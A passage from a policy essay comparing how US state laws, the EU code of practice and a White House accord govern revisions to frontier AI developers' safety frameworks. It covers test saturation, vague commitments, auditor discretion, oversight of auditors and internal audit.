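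Under the EU code, a developer would have to justify keeping a saturated biology test, because such a test cannot conclusively rule anything out. But the American state laws require a public justification only from a developer that changes its framework. The EU code therefore directly addresses the incentive to leave procedures unchanged.

It gives less protection against loosening. The developer in the example could truthfully record that it had replaced an obsolete test with a state-of-the-art one, and a reader of the entry might not notice that the new model no longer needed certain safeguards. People can also disagree about what counts as "state of the art". If most developers adopt the same popular benchmark, each can cite the others' use of it as evidence that it is the best available method.

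The Commission's AI Office can investigate after the change. Its enforcement powers, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could therefore examine the biology evidence itself rather than rely on the developer's account. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than any of the three states can seek for a single violation.

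The code is voluntary. A developer that found the code's standard too demanding could decline to sign, but it would then have to persuade the Commission that its own approach complied with the AI Act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed an accord on frontier AI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of control: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator checks whether it works as intended, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord carries no penalties and does not specify what an auditor should test.

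CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. A company could therefore hire its auditor before settling the standards that the auditor would check.

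The accord would have little effect on the biology swap. It lists biosecurity among the dangers, so the auditor might look at the new test. But the auditor would check whether controls work "as intended", and the company can change what it intends. The board committee might ask why the new model needs fewer safeguards, but the company would not have to tell the public why.

The table compares the five sets of rules.

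| Rules | Who judges a revision | By what test | When | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, then the Attorney General if there may be a violation | Whether the developer published a justification and follows its framework | After the change | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but the framework must be detailed | After the change | $1 million, then $3 million |
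| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor, then the Attorney General | Substantial compliance with the Act | At the annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code | The AI Office | Whether methods are state of the art | After the change | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | Whether controls work as intended | No fixed time | None |

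### Promising less

All three state laws penalize a developer for breaking a framework it wrote itself, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. An auditor can check two things in a framework that specifies 300 questions and a threshold of 80 percent, but almost nothing in one that promises "suitable biology evaluations." The developer could also swap tests without modifying the vaguer framework.

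Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments precise enough to check, and the company that wrote it has a 2 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent. With 10 commitments, the chance is about 18 percent. Deleting 30 commitments would therefore make the company look much more compliant without making its models any safer.

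The fines are too small to explain much of this incentive. A first violation costs a company just above the $500 million threshold at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, and a larger company a smaller share. A published finding that a company broke its commitments could do more damage, especially if it was about to sell shares or negotiate with a government.

Vague wording also has a legitimate use. If a framework commits a company to using the best available biology test without naming it, staff can replace a saturated test immediately. This removes one cause of procedures freezing in place, but it also makes weakened standards much harder to notice, because the framework's wording would be the same whether staff had chosen a better test or an easier one.

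The laws contain some obstacles to vague drafting. A New York prosecutor could argue that "suitable biology evaluations" does not describe the tests "in detail". Replacing precise commitments with vague ones would probably count as a material modification, which the developer would have to justify publicly. But a developer whose first framework was vague would have no such change to justify. Companies also have until 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, to rewrite their frameworks.

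A developer could also put its precise promises in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep separate documents for legal purposes. This protects a developer only partly, because the bans on misleading statements cover what it tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. A developer that published a detailed voluntary policy it had no intention of following could still be liable.

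Nobody has yet observed how developers write frameworks when they expect a statutory audit. Anthropic's move to less specific commitments came before the Illinois law passed, and the company gave other reasons for it. Researchers could look for an effect by counting the named tests and numerical thresholds in frameworks from 2026 to 2029. A fall would suggest an effect, although developers might also drop numbers because their tests had stopped working.

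Developers can write commitments that are easy to check without tying themselves to one test. For example, a developer could promise to use a biology test on which its previous model failed at least 20 percent of the problems. An auditor could check this in minutes, and the developer would have to replace the test once it became too easy. The developer could cheat by including faulty questions that no model can answer, so the auditor would also need to check that human experts can solve the problems.

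### Conclusions that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for a different kind of audit, though its several dozen contributors do not all endorse every claim. It proposes that auditors compare a developer's practices with industry best practice and the law as well as with the developer's own policies. Such an auditor could say that the old biology test was no longer good enough, a finding the Illinois Act may not allow.

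Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. For instance, if an auditor had written that the biology evidence was valid only while models scored below 85 percent on the questions, the conclusion would have lapsed as soon as a model scored 94.

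This is a good remedy for ossification because the developer can no longer rely on a favourable report based on an obsolete test. It also makes a change easier to justify, since the auditor has already said when the test will need replacing. But it does not ensure that the replacement is good, because the developer could choose an easier test and ask for a new conclusion.

The effect on loosening depends on whether the developer must keep its existing safeguards until an auditor accepts the new test. If it can relax them as soon as the old conclusion lapses, it has an incentive to let that happen. If it must keep them, it has an incentive to find a good test quickly. The ECB does something similar when it limits the benefit of a new bank model until an inspection.

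If audit conclusions lapsed often, repeating the reviews would take a lot of time. If a developer releases eight models a year and an auditor needs six weeks to review each one, the reviews take 48 weeks. Auditors could reduce this work by deciding which assumptions matter. For example, further training on scientific papers might invalidate a conclusion about biology, but a change to the model's writing style should not.

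### Reviews after important events

Brundage and colleagues propose dividing audit work by how quickly what is being audited changes. Auditors would periodically assess matters such as safety culture in depth, hold extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring to detect changes in how a deployed system behaves.

An extra review after the Hugging Face breach would have given OpenAI an outside opinion on which rules its framework lacked, but it would have come too late to prevent the breach.

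A revision that reduces safeguards could also trigger a review, much as bank supervisors look more closely at model changes that lower capital requirements. The biology swap would qualify because the new model needs stronger safeguards under the old test but not the new one. Developers could make most other changes without waiting, including those that only add tests. But a developer might avoid a review by splitting a revision into smaller ones, as banks can, or by describing a new model as a minor update.

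### Auditors who choose their own measures

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria rather than just confirm a developer's chosen approach. In the biology case, the auditor might run the old questions and the virologists' problems, then add a third test that the developer had not seen.

This makes ossification less likely because the auditor can drop a saturated test without the developer having to defend the decision. The developer would also find it harder to choose a convenient test or to train a model for the test it expects. It would know that it had to justify its judgement to someone whose methods it could not fully predict. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking under similar conditions.

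METR has worked in a similar way at Anthropic, though not as a statutory auditor. In November, it asked whether the company's models had already crossed a threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its policy might never have asked that question.

Developers can reasonably object that this gives auditors too much power. Two auditors might choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could not know in advance what would satisfy either. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by proposing a standard audit process and a chance for companies to correct factual errors. An auditor could also publish its criteria before seeing the results and keep the exact test questions secret.

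Results would also be harder to compare from year to year, unless the auditor repeated a few old tests alongside the new ones.

Discretion is useful only if the auditor is competent, and few people know enough about virology, AI models and auditing to do this work. Some of them have ties to the companies. The Illinois Act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It does not explicitly mention donations from the developer's employees to a non-profit auditor, the conflict Karnofsky had warned about at Anthropic.

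The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids making payment depend on the findings, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor with wide discretion could be lenient to avoid losing the client. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and limits on moving between industry and auditing jobs. They also want to explore other ways of paying auditors.

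### Who audits the auditors

Audit firms have raised the same concern about the White House accord. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points to a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules, partly to protect firms that do the work properly from cheaper competitors that don't. Schellman sells AI assurance services, and established firms could gain if strict rules kept newcomers out. But their concern is reasonable, since the companies agreed to hire auditors within four weeks and the accord sets no standard for the work.

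Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The proposed body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

Such a body could catch auditors who approve weak tests to please their clients. But it could also freeze procedures in place, because auditors who expect an inspection would have their own reason to prefer a familiar question set to a virologist's opinion. Government approval might also slow changes to the standards.

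Inspectors could reduce this problem by testing whether auditors find dangers. They might secretly train a model to help with a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, give it to several auditors, and see who notices. An auditor who found the hidden ability with an unusual method would do better than one who followed the standard steps and missed it. This would be expensive, and auditors might get better at finding planted abilities than real ones.

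### Boards that write the tests

Manheim, Martin and colleagues proposed a standards board that would decide which methods auditors should use and keep revising them. A board could save developers from each having to justify the same change to a test. If twelve developers each spend four weeks justifying the same replacement, they spend 48 weeks in total, whereas a board might spend ten weeks on a more careful justification that all of them could use. Outsiders would also have less reason to distrust the change, because the board would not gain from an easier test.

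The board's membership would matter. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They have much of the necessary expertise, but they would be setting the tests that their own models have to pass, and might settle on whatever the least careful company could accept. A board that included governments and outside scientists would be harder for companies to control but probably slower, as the long wait for a new European car emissions test suggests.

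A single official test would also encourage developers to tune their models to it, as carmakers tuned cars to the laboratory cycle, and every developer would miss the problems that the test missed. The board could limit this by approving several tests and letting auditors choose among them, or by specifying only the properties that a good test must have.

Starting in 2027, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. The department has no such duty to review developers' tests, and its recommendations have no force unless the legislature acts on them.

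### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but remain separate from the staff they check, ideally reporting to the board. The White House accord has a version of this arrangement, with an internal team and an independent board committee. Internal auditors can see results as they arrive, so when the first model scored 94 percent on the biology test, they could have pointed out that the test was saturated. They can also criticize a test without exposing the company to a hostile public reading, so they are well placed to keep procedures from ossifying.

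Internal reviewers are less reliable at stopping revisions that loosen safeguards. JPMorgan's internal reviewers approved a faulty risk model under pressure to work quickly. Internal auditors who report to a board committee have more protection from such pressure, but an AI company's directors may also want its models released on time. Someone outside the company should therefore examine any revision that reduces safeguards.

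External auditors could use the internal team's records to measure ossification. They could request a list of the tests that staff consider uninformative, with the date staff first said so and the outcome of each proposal to replace one. The Illinois Act seems to allow such a request, since the auditor must assess internal controls and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The list would include revisions that staff proposed and managers rejected, which public trackers and studies of published rules cannot count. But staff may stop putting criticism in writing if they know an auditor will read it, so the auditor would also need to interview them.
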